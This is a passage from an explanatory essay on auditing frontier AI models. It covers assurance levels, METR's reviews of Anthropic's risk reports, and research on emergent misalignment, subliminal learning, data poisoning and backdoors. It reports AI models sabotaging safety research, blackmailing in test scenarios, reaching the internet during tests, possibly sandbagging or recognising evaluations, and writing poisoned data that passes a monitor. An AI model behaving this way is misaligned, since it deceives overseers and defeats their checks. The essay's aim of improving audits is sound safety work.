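A company could also weaken a good test by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a dangerous model has an independent 30% chance of passing each audit, and its maker can hire auditors until one passes it. With three attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 66%. Someone who saw only the successful audit should put the risk that the model is dangerous at 6.8%, about twice what it would be if the company had to publish its first result and that result was a pass.

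Auditors rarely know how many dangerous models would pass their audit. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a fault in a model and count how many auditing teams find it.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a less numerical way to express how much a pass is worth. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

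| Level | Time and rough cost | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangers that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
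| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; material misrepresentations; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties; compromised hardware supply chains |
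| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1 an auditor has black-box access and takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2 the auditor also gets grey-box access, extensive internal documents and interviews with staff, and repeats a sample of the company's own tests. At AAL-3 the auditor has white-box access and can examine any part of the company. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware, and its intended uses include verifying agreements between countries. Brundage and colleagues give the cost figures as estimates "with very high uncertainty".

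The main difference between the scheme's lower two levels and its upper two is how they handle deception. The lower two should catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, while the upper two are meant to deal with a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

Every level of this scale, including AAL-1, involves the auditor testing the model, so a process-only audit does not meet any of them. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could uncover cherry-picked results, which an AAL-1 audit is not expected to do, but they would still fall short of AAL-1 if the auditors did not query the model.

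The levels are also clearer about dishonest companies than about misleading models. Auditors at AAL-2 would use a model's internals to investigate sandbagging, and at AAL-3 they would study those internals comprehensively. But Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the doubts that remain at AAL-3. The additions at AAL-4 mostly concern hardware, records and inspections. They would make it very hard for a company to hide a training run, but do much less to expose an objective that the company didn't know its model had.

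### Whether the upper levels have come closer

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year. AAL-3 looked at least very difficult, and AAL-4 looked infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

The CEOs of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessments, and Anthropic's is meant to be ongoing. That would supply two elements of AAL-3, a long engagement and wide access. The assessments completed so far were much smaller. The one at Anthropic involved a single METR employee and covered only part of the monitoring. The investigators at OpenAI could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had so much material that they handed a substantial part of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

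In August 2026 AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. Google could not see the test questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights. MINT Research reports that Google's own services still signed and verified the attestation, the hardware's signed statement of which code it had loaded, and that AVERI could not inspect all of that code. AAL-4 is supposed to hold up against a company that is actively cheating, so auditors at that level could not rely on the company in this way.

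The January 2026 judgement therefore still holds for both upper levels. AAL-3 is closer, and an AAL-3 engagement could perhaps begin in 2027 if Anthropic gives its evaluators authority to examine whatever they choose. Full assurance would take longer, since AAL-3 calls for several years of work. Developers and auditors have tried a few parts of AAL-4 on a small scale, but nobody has yet combined them.

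## What a review of documents can reveal

A review of documents meets none of the four levels, but it is quick to arrange and can expose serious weaknesses in a company's case that its models are safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out an unusually pure example for METR, working solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

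### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

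Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, so they did not get that access. METR takes no payment for its assessments, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it free use of their models.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and methodology but changed none of their conclusions. The veto still matters, because outsiders cannot count the reviews a company has blocked. METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic's reports before, so the company seems willing to tolerate some criticism.

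In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Those judgements are compatible, because a reviewer can find an argument weak and still believe its conclusion for other reasons, such as having tested similar models. The reviewer's agreement with the conclusion is then only weak evidence of the argument's quality.

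### Taking a safety case apart

Anthropic's misalignment section is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. A safety case suits a documentation-only audit because the auditor can examine it one claim at a time.

The auditor starts by listing the claims. Anthropic makes eight, and six of them fit into a table.

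| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about it | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Deliberately engineered by someone | Risk is low | No separate claim |

The other two claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

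Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in every context and nobody knew. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that such a model is very unlikely to exist.

Next, the auditor traces that claim to its evidence. Anthropic gives four arguments. Its experience with earlier models suggests that this kind of misalignment is unlikely. Its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes suggests that it is somewhat unlikely. The training these models went through is somewhat unlikely to have produced it. Finally, its alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

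None of these arguments is enough to support "very unlikely" by itself, so Anthropic has to combine them, and the result depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each argument alone would lower the probability to 20%. Four independent arguments would lower it to about 0.4%, but it would stay at 20% if all four would fail for the same reason.

The auditor therefore looks for a shared assumption. One candidate is that the models behave normally during tests. A model that recognised its tests could look well aligned in the alignment assessment. Earlier models could have misled Anthropic in the same way, which would weaken the argument from experience. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, may be more common than the company believes. An auditor can identify this assumption by reading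 the documents, but needs other evidence to judge how much it matters.

Missing steps in an argument are harder to find than bad ones, because nothing on the page draws attention to them. METR (2026) found one in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

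The same review found that Anthropic, in summarising a survey of staff about their use of the model, had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic could correct the miscounted answer by editing its summary, but it would have to run a new survey to fix these other weaknesses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), written to reflect changes that Anthropic planned to make, repeats the criticisms of the survey and of the overlooked possibility.

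Lastly, the auditor compares what the company did with what it promised. Anthropic's main promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The August report also describes changes to that policy, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An auditor should check the models against both the old and new thresholds, because otherwise a company could comply simply by loosening its thresholds.

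A long safety case may still be careless. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was "safe anyway", and that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open. Anyone who read the hazard list closely could have seen that the work was unfinished.

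### How METR's access varied

METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports drew on more material. The first of those reports, published in October 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The report was practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on.

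For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, internal materials and written answers, and interviewed staff. But the reviewers still had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and they thought their methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text and other materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment.

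METR also examined the redactions in the public version. Anthropic said in its April 2026 risk report that it removes text that could increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. Both grounds are reasonable, but only someone who has read the full text can tell whether the cuts make the public version misleading.

METR had the most access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and state whether any finding depended heavily on the missing text. These terms are better for readers than the October ones because readers who know about a redaction can at least be suspicious.

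| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, internal materials, written answers, staff interviews | Reviewers took many statements on trust |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Evaluation awareness may weaken the alignment assessment |
| May 2026 | Automated R&D, February report | Report and some non-public materials | Risk very low, but the report's evidence is inadequate |
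| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Internal report only | Risk low, but the methodology is questionable |
| November 2026 | Automated R&D, August report | Private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but models may have crossed a warning threshold |

The May review best shows how much a report can establish by itself. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. An auditor who had only the documentation would have been right to call the case inadequate, but could not have said whether the model was dangerous.

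The October and November reviews come closest to a comparison of access, since METR conducted both on the same report within a few weeks. METR accepted both times that the risk was low, but in November it thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic had judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but admitted it was less confident about this. This is apparently the same threshold, so the internal data may have let METR challenge a specific judgement. However, this is only one comparison, and the two reviews covered different sections.

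### What documents show that queries cannot

Documents can reveal facts about a model that its answers don't reliably show. Suppose Juniper's safety report gives test results for checkpoint 14, but the release record shows that the company launched checkpoint 17. Anyone who read both documents would notice the mismatch. An evaluator who only queried the released model could not tell which version the company had tested, and the two versions might answer most questions alike.

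Documents can also show that a company failed to meet a release gate, a condition for launching a model, such as having two executives read the risk assessment. If the executives approved Juniper's release on 9 May and the staff finished the assessment on 12 May, the executives cannot have read the final version before approving the release. Testing the model with prompts would not reveal this failure, because it happened in a meeting.

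Documents can also show whether a model's chain of thought affected its scores during training. Suppose the software that scored Juniper's answers also read its reasoning and gave lower scores whenever the reasoning mentioned cheating. Juniper might have learned to cheat less, or merely to stop mentioning it. An evaluator who found no mention of cheating in the reasoning could not tell which had happened. The scoring software's code and settings would show whether it could read the reasoning, but not what Juniper learned as a result.

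An auditor also learns more from more detailed documents. If Juniper's safety report gives only a percentage for the hacking tests, the auditor won't see that the run crashed halfway. If it also lists the number of completed tasks in each category, and the numbers add up to 230 instead of the planned 400, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 170.

### The GPT-5 checklist

Evaluators who test a model also need this kind of information. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning, partly to see whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, and concluded that this was unlikely. But the review would have been much weaker evidence if OpenAI had trained the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, and METR could not have ruled out such training by reading more of the reasoning.

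METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence that the capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. In effect, METR added a small documentation-only audit to a black-box evaluation. METR has since relied on similar written answers for other OpenAI models.

Outsiders cannot fully assess the checklist. Sato, a METR researcher, said in an online comment that METR had redacted some of the checklist's details and specific wording from the published evaluation, along with some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions.

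Staff who fill in a checklist have to look into each question before they answer it, and their precise answers are easier to prove false later than a general assurance that nothing is wrong. But one wrong answer can undermine several results. If OpenAI had been mistaken about how it trained the chain of thought, for instance, METR would have had to reconsider everything it had inferred from GPT-5's reasoning.

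### Reviews of compliance

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed that independent reviewers assess whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. They expected the reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks they identified were security risks, expense and possible damage to the company's reputation. They described minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches to each practical question, such as who should do the review, which information to use and what to publish.

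METR's reviewers check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion about risk, whereas a compliance reviewer checks whether Juniper's company ran the tests it had promised. A company could pass one review and fail the other. It might follow a poor testing plan exactly, or reach a sound conclusion after skipping a step that turned out not to matter.

The strictness of a compliance review also depends on the framework's wording. A reviewer can check whether a company kept a promise like "We will run all 400 hacking tasks on the final checkpoint", but almost any company could claim to have done "appropriate testing". Companies write these frameworks themselves, so a strict reviewer might encourage them to promise less. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors also judge a company's practices against regulations and industry best practices, which would reduce the benefit of writing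 a vague framework.

### Taking the company's word

The most serious objection to all these reviews is that the developer writes or selects most of the evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately encouraging "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An auditor can rely less on that presumption in several ways, but most of them require more than documents, which makes a documentation-only audit a broader process-only one.

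Examining raw records can reveal incidents that are missing from a developer's reports. After learning that some Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and, in July 2026, reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk report on that model in March, but could not have learned of the incident from it because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

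The episode also shows the limits of sampling. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. If each of the four incidents filled one transcript, an auditor who opened a million transcripts at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding any of them. Random samples are good for estimating how often staff skip a routine step, but to find a handful of serious incidents, an auditor needs a targeted search and a complete list of the material to search. An auditor who takes that list from the company will miss whatever the company has overlooked, so the list is worth comparing with an independent record, such as the bills for computing time.

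Interviews help auditors work out which records to request. The engineer who copied Juniper's partial score might mention the crash immediately if asked how the run went. Interviewing several people separately about the same event also makes a false account harder to sustain, and this works best when no manager is in the room.

Penalties for false statements give a company a reason to be careful about what it tells an auditor. An Illinois act, for example, bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its fines are small. The maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that the act requires to hire an auditor. The act also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which is fair to honest companies but means the penalty does little to prevent honest mistakes.

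A whistleblower can tell an auditor about things the company has kept out of its documents. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Those concerns may not reach the auditor, so the auditor should also give staff a confidential way to get in touch. Whistleblowing is especially useful against collusion, because a single participant can reveal it. But employees may still stay silent out of fear for their careers, so an auditor cannot conclude from a lack of reports that nothing is wrong.

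Penalties and whistleblowers do not help uncover a fault that nobody at the company has noticed. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests, and retroactively raised its estimate of one category of chemical and biological risk. During those months, Anthropic's staff could have answered an auditor's questions about the filters honestly and still been wrong. An auditor who sent the filters test requests might have found the gap.

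## Why a sound process does not settle what a model is like

Suppose Juniper's company has no such gap. Its staff carried out every step its policy requires, its reports are honest, and an auditor who can open any record and question any employee finds nothing wrong. Juniper could still be dangerous. The argument for this has three premises.

1. A process-only audit observes records of what people and software did while they made the model.
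2. The same recorded process is compatible with models that differ in the dangerous property.
3. The only records that bear directly on that property are test results, and these are no better than the tests.

If all three are true, a clean process-only audit cannot by itself rule the property out. This conclusion applies to the four failure classes in which the fault lies in the model, but not to skipped steps or false reports, which documents can expose.

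The first premise follows from the definition of a process-only audit, as long as "records" includes what staff say in interviews and what the auditor sees them do. The second is more controversial and, taken literally, doubtful. A complete record of Juniper's training would contain all the code, every training example and every random number the software used. Anyone who repeated the training from this record on the same hardware should get nearly the same model. But this would cost about as much as the original training, and the auditor would still have to test the copy, so the audit would no longer be process-only. The practical question is whether an auditor can tell from reading the records that the model has the property.

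An auditor can sometimes rule out a dangerous capability from the training records alone. If the records show that a company trained a model from scratch on one laptop in an afternoon, the model cannot run a hacking campaign. Frontier developers can't offer that reassurance, so only experiments with more capable models can support or refute the premise that a sound process does not settle what a model is like.

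### Similar records, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines such things as the network's starting weights. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. Models trained to detect eye disease in retinal photographs also diverged when the pictures came from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. An auditor comparing the paperwork for two of these models would have found that only the seed differed. These were ordinary errors, though, and they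 don't show that a change of seed could make a language model malicious.

A modest change in the training data can have a much larger effect on the model. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned (it said, for example, that AI should enslave humans), while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

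The control experiments matter most for an auditor. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, explained in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect vanished when the code was secure and essentially vanished when the user had asked for insecure code and given a reason. A record that described the data as "6,000 examples of insecure code" would therefore fit both a broadly misaligned model and a fairly normal one. An auditor who read the examples could have seen the difference, but before this experiment few people would have known what it meant.

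Other researchers have since found the effect in more settings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports producing it with reinforcement learning on reasoning models. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans described an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and later tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. Training logs might well have shown the cheating, so a process auditor would have had a warning sign but no reliable way to tell how far the problem had spread.

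A model trained to misbehave in one narrow setting can come to misbehave in others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow setting, but that general misalignment fits the training data better and is less easily disrupted. Training therefore tends to produce general misalignment.

Some evidence gives hope that a model's character can be predicted from its training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to find runs that fitted the data as well but left the model better aligned in general. They found no strong examples, so with the data fixed, the outcome seems to have been fairly stable. They could also partly predict the model's scores on individual questions after fine-tuning,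 but they used its activations from before fine-tuning, which an auditor would not find in the company's records.

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is the hardest case for an auditor who has only records. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning. A misaligned teacher could pass on misalignment in the same way, and an auditor who read every line of the dataset could see only numbers.

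It is unclear how much subliminal learning happens in a company's main training runs. The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a related effect when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small model, but in most of those runs it disappeared as training went on. Subliminal learning may therefore be rarer in practice than in the laboratory. Still, a sensible process auditor would ask which model wrote each dataset, and under what instructions, because the answers could reveal a risk that isn't visible in the data.

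### What screening the data can miss

Developers screen their training data for harmful material. An auditor can check whether the screen ran, what it removed and who reviewed the borderline cases. It is harder to tell whether the data that passed is safe to train on.

Filtering training data can fail to remove a trait even when nobody is trying to defeat the filter. A Google DeepMind team had found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so filtering the fine-tuning data was an obvious way to remove unwanted traits. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that this filtering worked surprisingly poorly. They studied three traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. For the last two, they found small sets of prompts where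 dropping the examples did not remove the trait, but having a different model write the answers did. They still do not know which features of the remaining data cause the traits. A company's record that it deleted the suspicious examples could therefore be accurate even if the model might still blackmail people.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded when given enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, and such monitors are only one of Anthropic's defences, so the result tells us little about how often harmful data gets through by accident. But it does mean that passing the monitor is weaker evidence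 that the data is safe if someone with access to the monitor wanted to get something past it.

Clarke and colleagues found a problem that better screening of individual examples might not solve. They told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German, even after much longer training. But adding 100,000 harmless lists written for other users helped to create a backdoor, so that the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

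German is a harmless trait, so the researchers also tried a worse one. They fine-tuned a model on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, under a prompt that asked it to do so. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before any fine-tuning. When clean examples made up most of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt but hardly changed under an ordinary assistant prompt.

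Suppose two contractors supply data for Juniper. Each trains a small model on its own batch, tests the model thoroughly, finds nothing wrong and certifies the batch as harmless. Both certificates could be accurate, and Juniper could still learn a backdoor from the two batches together. An auditor should therefore ask whether the company tested a model trained on the final mixture. Clarke and colleagues built their poisoned data on purpose, and their language-model experiments used only two small models. They showed that this can happen, but not that it happens in ordinary development.

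Clean data later in training may not undo the effects of earlier poisoned data. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), describes a study in which researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models further on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was present, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. (If every prompt were equally susceptible, that would mean about 8% of single attempts.) It never did so on ordinary requests. The larger models were more vulnerable. An auditor who examined only the post-training records would have found no poisoned data.

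### When the records include test results

A file on Juniper will normally contain its test scores, which are direct evidence about the model. Logs of what Juniper did during training and internal use are direct evidence too, so they need to count as informal tests in the third premise. Both kinds of record cover only the situations the model happened to meet. Even if Juniper scored well, the auditor still has to decide whether it would behave well in other situations.

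Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people in fictional test scenarios illustrate the difficulty. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also reasoned about ethics reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these answers reduced it to about 1%.

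Training on scenarios so close to the tests improved results on those tests but did not reduce misalignment on a separate set of automated audits. The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. This produced the same improvement on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Two companies could therefore both report a misbehaviour rate of about 1% for models that behave considerably differently in other situations.

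Here a process auditor has an advantage over someone who only reruns the test. The auditor could see from the training records that the company had trained the model on scenarios resembling the test, which is a good reason to discount the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after such training, but according to Kutasov and colleagues it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. An auditor with the records would have had reason to be suspicious of the score, but could not have learned from them what the model would do in those situations.

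Alignment training seems to generalise much better in some cases than in others. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in August 2026 Anthropic researchers reported that AI agents had found fixes for ten common alignment failures, and that the best method still worked in a separate behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times larger. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash to have certain traits and found that the traits held up in situations unlike those in training. An auditor who reads that a company gave its model alignment training therefore can't tell from that whether the training worked broadly.

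Lindsey's team studies the inside of Anthropic's models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. The team presumably sees far more of Anthropic's training records than any outside auditor does. If those records were enough to predict what a model would be like, the team would have less need to look inside it.

### The comparison with aircraft software

For the most critical systems in civil aircraft, the usual target is no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In separate 1993 papers, Butler and Finelli and Littlewood and Strigini argued that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such a low rate, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Regulators therefore rely largely on evidence about how engineers made the software. If that evidence is good enough for an aircraft, it is fair to ask why it should not be good enough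 for a chatbot.

The code in aircraft software can be traced to a specification. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers write detailed requirements, link the code to them and test the software against each one. A reviewer can then ask which requirement a piece of code serves. The software that trains Juniper might pass such a review, but Juniper's behaviour comes from its weights, which no engineer wrote. Companies do publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but nobody can yet point to the weights that implement a particular sentence of such a description.

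An auditor can read a model's training examples and ask why each one is there, but reviewing them may not work like reviewing code. A reviewer of aircraft software can often examine one component at a time, because engineers go to great lengths to keep components from interfering with each other. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of one batch of training data can depend on what is in the others.

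So the reply is mostly right, but it overstates the value of specifications. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. The software broadly met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. The reply also does not apply to everything an AI company builds. The permission system that limits what Juniper can reach and the code that logs its actions are ordinary software whose requirements an engineer can write down. For these parts, the comparison with aviation is good, and process evidence deserves about as much weight as it gets in aviation.

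The 1993 papers give the objection too little support. They argued that testing could not establish extremely low failure rates, which does not imply that process evidence can. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any evidence then available could justify confidence in such low rates. DO-178C also assigns no failure rate to software that meets it. Much of the trust in aircraft software comes from decades of service in which it has rarely caused a crash. A frontier model that its maker replaces within a year has no comparable history.

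AI companies also face many common failures. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of Anthropic's test scenarios before the extra training, so a few dozen prompts of the right kind would have exposed the problem. The argument that testing is hopeless applies to failures that occur once in a billion hours, and does not justify skipping tests that would find common ones.

### Does good process make bad models rarer?

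One can accept all three premises and still think a process audit is good evidence. Companies that check their data, investigate odd results and delay a release when something looks wrong probably produce fewer dangerous models. If so, a clean audit should lower our estimate of the risk. For example, if it halved the odds that a model is dangerous, a 10% risk would fall to about 5.3%. That reduction would be useful, but few people would call a model with a 5.3% risk safe.

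Some evidence suggests that process matters this much or more. Kutasov and colleagues made their advice conversations in several steps, and in the last step had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution better. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A record showing that a company had taken these steps would be informative.

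However, the researchers learned which steps mattered by testing the resulting models. A process auditor can use that knowledge, but it may go out of date as training methods change. The steps they identified are also technical steps in making data, whereas much of what a compliance auditor checks is managerial, such as who approved a release. The researchers did not test managerial steps, which could matter a lot or hardly at all.

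To find out whether sound processes produce fewer dangerous models, researchers would need a large group of models, an auditor's score for the process behind each one, and a separate measure of whether each model is dangerous. Auditors would have to score the processes before anyone saw the test results, because a bad result would make the process look worse in hindsight. The tests would have to be equally thorough for every model and different from any that the developers had trained against. Researchers could then compare how often high-scoring and low-scoring processes produced dangerous models.

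A study of whether good processes produce fewer dangerous models would struggle to find enough models. If good processes produced dangerous models 5% of the time and poor ones 10%, the study would need about 435 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Frontier developers release far fewer. They also differ in much besides process, so if the most careful company also built the most capable models, its models might look more dangerous despite its care.

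Counting publicly reported incidents would be cheaper but could be badly misleading. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find and disclose more incidents than one that never looks, so a simple count would make the careful company look worse.

An experiment on small models is more feasible. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred training runs to a strict or a loose process, insert the same kinds of bad data into both, and have testers examine the finished models without knowing which process produced them. This would show whether particular checks reduce the number of bad models, and by how much. The results might not carry over to frontier models, especially since the pretraining study found that larger models were easier to poison.

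## What querying a model can reveal

The most direct way to find out whether Juniper is dangerous is to give it dangerous tasks. A black-box auditor does this through an API and judges Juniper by its replies and its use of any tools it has.

### How a black-box audit works

Most audits start with a test set, a fixed list of questions or tasks and a way to score the answers. The UK AI Security Institute has one with 95 narrow cybersecurity tasks in four tiers of difficulty. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Test sets are easy to rerun and make models easy to compare, but they cover only the dangers their writers thought of.

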